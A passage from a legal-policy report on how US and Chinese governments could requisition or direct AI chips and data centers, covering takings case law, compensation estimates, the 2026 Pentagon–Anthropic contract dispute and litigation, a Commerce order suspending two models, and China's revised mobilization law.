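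*Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) went further. The Army had taken over an Omaha laundry in 1942 and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. When the government takes land permanently, it usually doesn't pay for lost business, because the owner can open somewhere else. But this taking was temporary. The laundry's owners had to wait for their plant and couldn't sensibly build another, so the Court held by 5 to 4 that the government also owed something for the customer relationships it had in effect taken.

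The government may have to cover losses too. It seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine from May to October 1943 to avert a strike, and the mine lost money. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court upheld an award of about $2,240 for the part of the loss that came from a wage increase the government had approved. Four justices would have made the government bear operating losses generally, as any business owner does. Justice Stanley Reed, who cast the fifth vote, took a narrower view and focused on losses that the government's own decisions had caused. If officials brought in expensive security staff to run a data center, the owner could rely on either approach to avoid paying for them.

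An emergency can distort the market price that courts are supposed to use. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a dispute over a requisitioned tugboat, the Court held that the government didn't have to pay for an increase in value that its own wartime need had created. If chip rents doubled because the Pentagon was commandeering chips, government lawyers would cite that case to argue for paying the earlier rent.

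### Why a cloud tenant may get nothing

The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate at well below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 production and told it not to fill Omnia's contract. Omnia sued for its lost profits. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had made the contract impossible to perform but had not taken it. The government did have to pay the steelmaker for the steel it took.

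An AI company that rents compute is in much the same position as Omnia. If the government took a cloud company's chips, it would pay the cloud company. The AI company could lose a training run, its customers and the benefit of a cheap long-term lease, and have no constitutional claim for any of it. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act could also block the AI company's claim against the cloud company if the cloud company had been obeying an order under that Act.

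Some tenants might escape this result. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government had requisitioned a hydroelectric company's power at Niagara Falls, so a paper mill lost water that it had a right to draw from the company's canal. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the mill compensation because the mill's right to the water was property and the government had taken it. A tenant that leases an identified hall, or particular machines for its exclusive use, could compare itself to the mill. A customer with an ordinary contract for a number of chip-hours looks more like Omnia.

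At Abilene, Oracle should have a claim for the chips and for its lease on the site. OpenAI's claim would depend on whether its contract gives it rights in particular equipment or only a right to service. Tenants who worry about requisition could therefore ask for contracts that identify the machines, although many leases say the landlord keeps any compensation the government pays. The government would owe a tenant for property it took directly, such as a copy of the tenant's model weights, but it could often use the chips without taking the weights.

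### A bill for 100,000 chips

If the government takes 100,000 chips for 90 days, it gets 216 million chip-hours (2,160 hours per chip). The bill then depends mainly on the type of chip and which price a court accepts.

For Nvidia's B200, a widely used recent chip, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a market price of $9.52 an hour on November 28, 2026. At that price, the rent would be $2.06 billion. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*, the price list of an Amsterdam-based cloud company, shows $8.50 an hour for the same chip without a long-term commitment, which would reduce the rent to $1.84 billion. The older H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November, so 100,000 of those would cost about $640 million.

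| What the government pays for | Price used | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days of H100 rent | $2.95 per chip-hour | $0.64 billion |
| 90 days of B200 rent, cloud company's list price | $8.50 per chip-hour | $1.84 billion |
| 90 days of B200 rent, market price | $9.52 per chip-hour | $2.06 billion |
| The same B200 rent plus lost business | Assumed loss of $2 billion | $4.06 billion |
| Purchase of 100,000 B200 chips alone | $30,000 to $40,000 per chip | $3 billion to $4 billion |
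| Purchase of 100,000 GB300 chips in complete racks | $5 million per rack of 72 | $6.9 billion |

Lawyers could argue over the rent for years because market prices vary by measure and date. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals of H100s averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For 216 million chip-hours, the difference is about $170 million. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. None of these figures is the price of 100,000 chips wired together, which few customers rent at short notice. Large customers usually get discounts, but the scarcity of clusters that size could push the price up.

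Whether compensation should include lost business depends on who owns the chips. A cloud company earns its revenue by renting out chips, so a full market rent already replaces most of what it loses, and paying for lost revenue as well would compensate it twice. An AI company that owns its cluster and uses it to serve millions of subscribers has a better claim under *Kimball Laundry*. If, hypothetically, the business was worth $20 billion and lost a tenth of its value while customers went elsewhere, the extra $2 billion would roughly double the government's bill. A court might award much less, because *Kimball Laundry* requires payment for the temporary use of customer relationships rather than for every lost profit.

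If the government kept the chips, it would owe their market value. A B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, according to gentic.news, so 100,000 new ones would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting servers or networking. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts a complete rack of 72 GB300 chips, a newer type, at about $5 million. At that price, 100,000 chips would fill 1,389 racks and cost $6.9 billion, not counting the building or its power supply. Used machines might be worth less.

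These prices could lead a government to buy. At $9.52 an hour each, 100,000 B200s would cost almost $23 million a day to rent, so the total rent would exceed the price of the chips alone after roughly four to six months. This comparison makes buying look cheaper than it is, because the rent also covers electricity, staff and a working network. Even so, officials who expected an emergency to last a year would have good reason to consider condemnation, if they could find a law that allowed it for chips.

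### How fast a court can act, and what it can give back

A federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two, but a judge who hears that lives depend on a cluster may well hesitate, as the first judge did in the steel case. The government can also appeal and ask to keep the property in the meantime. If a challenge moved as fast as the steel case, the owner of the 100,000 chips would win on day 55 and get back only the last 35 days of a 90-day seizure. In the much slower tariff litigation, the Supreme Court ruled more than ten months after Trump announced his broadest tariffs, and by then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review. At that pace, the ruling would come more than seven months after the seizure ended.

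A company's win in court might not end the matter. Kavanaugh, who considered the tariffs lawful, said the majority had in essence decided that Trump "checked the wrong statutory box". He noted that other laws might justify most or all of the same tariffs. A president who lost a case over one seizure law could place a new order under another and take the data center again if the company refused the order.

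Whether an owner can get seized property back or only money depends largely on whether the seizure was lawful. When Congress has authorized a taking, courts generally won't stop it as long as the owner can sue for compensation afterward, usually in the Court of Federal Claims. Truman's lawyers argued that the same principle applied to the steel mills because the companies could claim damages later. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because earlier cases made it doubtful that owners could recover anything for an unauthorized taking, and because the harm from government operation of a going business would be hard to measure. Both points would help a data center owner seek an injunction.

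Because of that doubt about payment, owners whose cases move slowly could end up with neither the chips nor the money. A federal appeals court reduced this risk in 1998 by holding that owners can claim compensation when officials act within the general scope of their duties, even if the officials misread the law. Owners might still have no such claim if the official had no plausible authority to act.

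A judge can order officials to leave a building and hand back the passwords, but can't make a model's weights secret again once officials have copied them, or restore a company's lead over competitors that kept training. Compensation for such losses is uncertain and could take years. The Supreme Court decided the *Kimball Laundry* case almost seven years after the Army took the plant, and *Pewee Coal* about eight years after the government seized the mine. Owners can claim interest for the delay, but after a wait that long, an AI company's chips would be several generations out of date.

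## What happened when the US government used or threatened such powers against AI companies?

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026 but never issued an order under it. When the company refused to change its contract terms, the government tried to bar it from federal work instead. One court has struck down part of that exclusion, and another has upheld the rest. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which it did within about a day. Neither the exclusion nor the export controls gave the government any compute.

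### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

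In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

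Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its sensitive computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

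Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it had six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Neither post mentioned the Defense Production Act.

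The two sides still kept negotiating. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The military also kept using Claude. American strikes on Iran used the company's technology hours after Trump announced the ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026).

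### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

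The government mainly argued that it could not rely on Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could alter its model's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. He feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders can't be sure what they can count on when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

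Anthropic answered with evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Government lawyers then shifted their argument to future versions of Claude, which the company could train to behave differently.

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that an open disagreement over contract terms was not sabotage under section 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' private dealings with the company. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against the government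 because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, only days before officials labeled it a danger.

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

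On September 25 the court upheld that designation 2 to 1. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. They rejected the free-speech claim because they found the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term, not on its support for AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deceptive, subversive acts, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

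The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. One designation is therefore void and the other remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

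### What the Act might have required of Anthropic

Because Hegseth never carried out the threat, neither court had to decide what the Defense Production Act allows. The day after the threat, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein published an analysis, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but in the analysis he credits the government with several good arguments. He considers three demands the government could make.

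An ordinary priority order is the easiest to defend. It would give the government the same Claude that everyone else gets, but sooner. That would not have settled the dispute, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude and objected to the terms.

A demand for Claude without the contractual limits is harder to classify. The government could argue that it was asking for an existing product on different terms, since the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same. It could also cite the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Either way, the company could cite Commerce Department rules that let a supplier refuse an order over terms of sale or because it doesn't sell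 the item, though Commerce can override both grounds.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government, but that advantage is uncertain given James Baker's doubts about such a rarely used power.

The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act does not clearly authorize the government to make a company create one. Government lawyers could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. They would still have to persuade judges who expect Congress to use clear language when it grants a major power.

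### The iPhone cases

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the security on a phone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple objected, and the FBI withdrew its request after it found another way into the phone. In a New York case, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". No appeals court decided the question.

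The government relied in those cases on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. It has no provision for making companies produce things. The Defense Production Act does authorize compulsion, so the government would start with a stronger case against an AI company than the FBI had against Apple. A company that objects to building something new could still use the comparison, because judges might accept that the government can direct production but refuse to let it order a product that defeats the purpose of the original.

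### Whether retraining is compelled speech

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment. If a company makes editorial choices when it decides what its model will and won't do, an order to undo them might compel it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that using algorithms to select content is sometimes protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers training AI models.

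This argument differs from the one Lin accepted. She ruled on retaliation, which means punishing a company for its public statements. A company can face retaliation whether or not its product is a form of speech. Neither she nor the appeals court decided whether a model's behavior is its developer's speech.

### What carries over to raw compute

The Pentagon wanted to control how it could use a model. Most of these disputes would matter less if it wanted chips, because cloud companies already let customers run their own software. The table matches each demand with the nearest order for compute. These comparisons are inferences, since nobody has litigated such an order.

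| Demand on an AI company | Nearest order to a cloud company | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to an existing model | A share of its chips, ahead of other customers | Almost everything; this is the government's strongest case |
| The same model without usage limits | The same chips, without the company's acceptable-use rules | The argument over terms of sale, but only if the planned use would break those rules |
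| A retrained model | Custom software, or a cluster rebuilt to a government design | The objection to making a new product; the free-speech objection is much weaker |

A cloud company would struggle to argue that renting out processors expresses an opinion, but it could claim retaliation if officials chose its data center over similar ones because its chief executive had criticized them. Lin relied heavily on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, so officials would have a better chance of defending an order in court if they described it in terms of chips and delivery dates.

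Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic was more directly connected to compute, because Amazon and Google, both major Pentagon contractors, supply the company's cloud computing. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that if contractors had to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, it would lose the compute it needs to operate. The government would have deprived a company of its clusters without owning, renting or seizing any chips. Lin's ruling set the ban aside, and the 2018 law upheld in Washington concerns the Pentagon's own supply chain, not its contractors' private business.

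The Washington ruling could still affect cloud companies, many of which reserve the right to suspend customers who break their rules. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon might argue that this right creates a risk that the company will deny service to the military. A cloud company that wanted to keep its military business would then have a reason to drop such terms before anyone ordered it to. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for increasing uncertainty for contractors.

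### The order to withdraw two models

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had done so by the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company's other models stayed available.

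Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen only a narrow technique, which found minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set by statute.

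A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives Commerce power over exports of sensitive technology. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's employees. The rules also let Commerce impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a regulation.

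Anthropic might have had a good argument against the order. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not itself an export. A user who sends questions to a model on an American server doesn't receive the model's weights, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. But criminal violations of the 2018 act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under the Defense Production Act. A company with users around the world would take a large risk by keeping a model running while its lawyers argued the point.

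The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

The government took no chips and could not have used this order to run the models itself, so the episode is a better precedent for stopping a use of compute than for acquiring compute. An order barring foreign nationals from working with a cluster could likewise force a company to shut down far more than the order named, if the company depended on foreign engineers or couldn't quickly separate foreign tenants from American ones.

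### Offers of money for energy projects

President Trump's 2026 determinations on energy infrastructure use the Defense Production Act in a milder way, through Title III, which provides financial incentives. Before using Title III's main purchasing power, the president generally has to find that a product or capability is essential to national defense, that industry won't supply it in time without help, and that government support is the most practical solution. Officials can then offer purchases, purchase commitments or other aid to companies willing to expand production.

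These determinations cover energy supply, so a data center would benefit mainly as a customer, for example if a subsidized factory delivered its transformers sooner. They don't give the government a claim on the chips, and a company can decline the money. A data center owner who accepted it might agree by contract to reserve some capacity for the government in return.

### Pressure without a formal order

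The threat to use the Defense Production Act did not change Anthropic's position, and the company refused before the government had issued any order. Baker has observed that the government can sometimes get a result through consultation just because it has potential authority, and Rozenshtein suggested that Hegseth might be counting on this. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and immediately ask a court to block it.

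The Pentagon could drop the threat because it had other suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted its terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after Anthropic's designation. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may allow any lawful use. A government that needed 100,000 chips wired together would have fewer alternatives. It would gain little by excluding one of the few companies that had them, so it would have more reason to issue a formal order.

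Exclusion can also cost a company more than the penalties for disobeying a priority order. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. A company that loses government contracts this way would find it hard to claim just compensation, because the government has declined to buy from it rather than taken its property. Exclusion is therefore cheaper for the government than requisition, as long as it doesn't need what the company sells.

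Neither episode tested whether the Defense Production Act lets the government rewrite a supplier's terms, or whether a company would obey an order to displace its paying customers. Anthropic switched off its own models in June using staff and systems it already controlled, but a company ordered to hand over a cluster would have to keep its machines running for someone else.

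## What can the Chinese state order AI and cloud companies to do?

Chinese law lets the government requisition data centers and chips once it has ordered a defense mobilization, and local governments have similar powers in lesser emergencies. The central government rarely needs these powers. It owns the largest telecom carriers, licenses cloud companies, and can change a private firm's plans with an unpublished instruction, as it has done since 2025 to steer companies away from Nvidia's chips. Ordering companies to pool the country's compute would be easier than actually pooling it, because much of it sits in small sites with chips that don't work well together.

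### When the state can mobilize

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, revised the 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law on August 28, 2026, effective October 1. Mobilization means taking measures to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

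The Standing Committee decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president then issues the order. The law doesn't require a war. The 2010 text, reproduced in the Chaozhou Municipal Government's *中华人民共和国国防动员法*, allowed mobilization in response to a threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. The revision adds threats to "development interests", which it doesn't define. Kwiatkowski argues in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that the phrase could cover sanctions or export controls. On that reading, a tighter American embargo on AI chips could justify mobilizing the chips China already has.

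According to the official text in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), if a direct threat demands an immediate response, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can use the law's measures without waiting for the Standing Committee, as long as they report to it at the same time.

Analysts differ on how much the revision changes. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, finds that the revision makes China much more able to mobilize technological and digital resources quickly, but does not fundamentally change the system. It finds no sign that Beijing is planning an offensive soon. It also argues that the law in effect removes state bodies from decision-making in favor of the Communist Party. The law keeps their formal roles but puts the commission that coordinates mobilization under the Party leadership.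 Xi Jinping already heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, so this may make little practical difference.

### Which property it can take

The April draft of the revision, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), lets governments at county level and above requisition "civilian resources" after a mobilization order if official reserves can't meet the need in time. The term covers facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals "own or use" for production, services or daily life. A data center is a facility and a chip is equipment, so Chinese officials would not have to argue that computing is a form of manufacturing, as American officials might. Because the term covers what an operator uses as well as what it owns, the operator couldn't refuse on the grounds that the chips belonged to someone else.

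Under the draft, the armed forces must submit a request, and the civilian government then requisitions the property, registers it and gives its holder a receipt. The draft exempts homes, household necessities, the essentials of welfare institutions and anything protected by other laws. Kwiatkowski found no exemption for foreign-invested companies in the final law.

The final version of the new law adds "expropriation", which lets the state keep what it takes. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already provides for compensation after "expropriation or requisition", so the change is smaller than a Taiwanese security analyst suggested when calling the new law "a blank check", as quoted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. The change could still matter for chips, because China's Civil Code allows the state to expropriate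 land and buildings but only to requisition movable property temporarily. A power to expropriate civilian resources in general would make it easier for the state to keep the servers as well as the building.

The draft requires the government to return requisitioned property promptly after use, and to restore its original function if the military has modified it. It also entitles owners to "fair and reasonable" compensation for damage, loss and direct economic losses. The word "direct" probably excludes much of what an AI company would lose, such as customers who moved to a competitor. A tenant whose training run was interrupted might get nothing, like the plaintiff in the American *Omnia* case. Chinese courts are not independent enough of the Party to offer much help.

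If a company refuses, the draft requires the government to set a deadline and then enforce the requisition. The government may also impose a fine. In wartime, China's Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison for serious cases of refusing a military requisition.

None of this gives officials a general power to take clusters in peacetime. But the draft leaves requisitions for military exercises and training to separate rules made by the State Council and the Central Military Commission, so the military could practice using a private data center without a mobilization order.

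### Engineers, suppliers and networks

China's draft mobilization law makes most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable for "defense service", which includes supporting military operations. The age limits don't apply to people with special technical skills. The final law also requires companies in sectors such as telecommunications and cybersecurity to provide these services and train for them in peacetime, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026). Chinese regulators license cloud computing as a telecom service, so cloud companies would probably be included. The state could then demand a cluster's staff along with its machines, although it couldn't make the staff work as well as before. The American seizure laws, by contrast, don't let the government keep a data center's engineers at work.

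Another provision resembles an American priority order. After mobilization, companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production must serve those needs first. The provision doesn't list computing power, but an arms maker that rented chips to design a weapon could plausibly claim priority. The same rule could hurt a data center, because its electricity supplier would have to serve arms plants first.

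The broadest power is to take what the law calls special measures. The draft lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission control telecommunications, information networks, energy and other industries in the mobilized area, and take "other special measures" as needed. This is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a power to allocate compute nationwide. According to Datenna, the final law adds that special measures must be necessary, reasonable and timely. Those terms still leave officials wide discretion.

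### Emergency and intelligence laws

Several other laws let officials demand property or cooperation. All but the first in the table can apply without a mobilization order.

| Law | When it applies | What it provides | What it doesn't authorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Law (2020 revision) | Defense mobilization | The state may "expropriate or requisition" equipment, facilities, premises and other property | Taking property in ordinary peacetime |
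| Emergency Response Law (2024 revision) | Natural disasters, accidents, and public health or public security emergencies | Governments from county level up "may requisition" equipment, facilities and premises | Keeping the property once the emergency is over |
| Martial Law (1996) | Turmoil, riots or serious disturbances | Local governments may "temporarily requisition" buildings, premises and facilities | Taking property outside the area under martial law |
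| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Intelligence work | Organizations and citizens must "support, assist and cooperate with" it | Requisitioning computers, which are not on its list of property |

The Emergency Response Law is the easiest law for local officials to use. If a cyberattack that counted as an emergency shut down a city's hospitals, the city could requisition servers from a nearby data center to restore service. Using the law for a months-long training run would be hard to justify. In its explanation of the law's revision, the State Council acknowledged that unclear protections had made it easy for officials to harm people's lawful interests (*关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明*, NPC Observer, 2024).

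Requisition powers can set local governments against each other. In February 2020, during the Covid pandemic, the city of Dali in Yunnan province requisitioned masks passing through on their way to Chongqing. Provincial authorities publicly criticized the city, and it had to return the masks it hadn't already handed out. A county with a large data center could cause a similar conflict by requisitioning chips that companies or agencies elsewhere rely on.

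The Martial Law lets the state act faster in a smaller area. CECC's *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China (Chinese Text)* (1996) requires the Standing Committee to approve martial law across a whole province, but allows the State Council to impose it on part of one. In an extreme emergency, the commander on the spot can order a requisition directly.

The National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to cooperate only with intelligence work and only "in accordance with law", though foreign governments often cite it as proof that companies must do whatever the state asks. Its separate requisition clause lists vehicles, communications tools, premises and buildings. Officials could use that clause to enter a data center, but they would have to interpret "communications tools" very broadly to cover AI chips. Even so, a cloud company would find it very hard to refuse an intelligence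 agency's request for some computing time.

### Control without a formal order

The Cairo Review calls China's approach to AI companies "state steering". It argues that Beijing has so many ways to influence these companies that it has less need than Washington to seize anything.

The simplest way for the state to get compute is through companies it owns. The state controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which run the national networks and three large cloud businesses. The Party chooses their top executives, and the Party committee inside each company considers major decisions before the board does. A ministry that wants compute from one of them can therefore deal with managers whose careers depend on the Party. The agency that oversees the central state-owned companies has also been pushing them to invest more in compute, which increases the supply the state can get this way.

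Private companies have Party organizations too, but with a weaker formal role. These organizations are supposed to make sure the company follows the law and Party policy, while the owners and managers run the business. They also give officials a channel for information and advice, and outsiders can't easily tell how often that advice amounts to an order.

The government has also bought small stakes, known as special management shares, in some internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Another state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023. These stakes are mainly a tool for supervising news and video, and are poor evidence that the state directs any company's data centers.

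Regulators have more direct influence through permits. A cloud company needs a telecom license, and companies must register AI services for the public before launching them. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026, raised the fines for violations, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). But executives probably worry more about losing a license, or waiting months for approval of a new model, than about a fine. No leading Chinese AI company is known to have fought a government demand in court as Anthropic did.

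Like jhallard, the Cairo Review warns that state control could drive away a lab's best researchers. It expects Beijing to consider harsher measures only in exceptional cases, such as a crisis over Taiwan or leading labs coming to rely on foreign clusters in ways the leadership found unacceptable. Even then, it expects tighter licensing, mandatory government access and controlled allocation of compute to come before formal expropriation.

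### Instructions about Nvidia chips

The best-documented case of informal state direction over AI hardware concerns which chips companies buy. In July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with export rules. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the H20 contained any backdoor. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

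In September the regulator went further and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, but told their server suppliers to stop work after receiving the instruction.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with widespread compliance. It sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before American restrictions took full effect. In the quarter that ended in October, when sales were legal again under license, it sold only about $50 million. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Buyers may also have feared that Washington would restrict sales again, so Beijing's pressure may not explain the whole fall.

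In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or cancel plans to buy them. This came closer to control of a cluster than the earlier instructions, because it affected machines already in place. But the state funded these projects, so it had influence as a funder as well as a regulator.

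Officials can relax such instructions as easily as they impose them. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs was blocking the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. About two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved several hundred thousand for a few large companies. Approving purchases case by case lets the government influence who gets scarce chips without publishing an allocation rule. The government has not publicly told a private company to give up chips already in use or hand a working cluster to someone else.

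### What the national computing network can do

Since 2022 the government has been trying to link the country's data centers through a program called East Data, West Computing. It designated eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap land and electricity, to handle work from the crowded eastern cities. The current Five-Year Plan has a chapter on the supply of computing power, according to NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026). The plan also covers compute leasing and national monitoring and dispatch, according to the Cairo Review.

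Computing power is harder to "dispatch" than electricity. A grid can deliver the same electricity from any power station, but a computing job needs compatible chips, the right software, and often a large amount of data copied to the site first. The existing platforms mostly keep registers of capacity, match customers with suppliers, and send suitable jobs to the centers that have joined. China Telecom's platform, Xirang, does this with the company's own data centers and those of its partners.

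The industry ministry runs a national computing platform and had connected it to ten provincial ones by August 2025. Its May 2025 plan aims to standardize connections between the country's "public" computing resources by 2028. Private companies can sell spare capacity through these platforms, and some do. But there is no public evidence that ByteDance or Alibaba has connected its main training clusters in a way that lets officials assign work to them, or that any platform can remove a paying customer's job.

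A mobilization order could give officials the legal authority to require these connections, but the company's engineers would still have to create accounts, open the network and clear existing work off the chips. Officials could prepare in peacetime by using surveys to learn where the chips are. The revised mobilization law requires regularly updated surveys of the country's resources, and companies must answer them accurately. Another article tells the state to collect data for mobilization "according to law", so Datenna goes too far in arguing that the article removes any meaningful barrier between civilian companies and the military.

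### Could Beijing pool its compute quickly?

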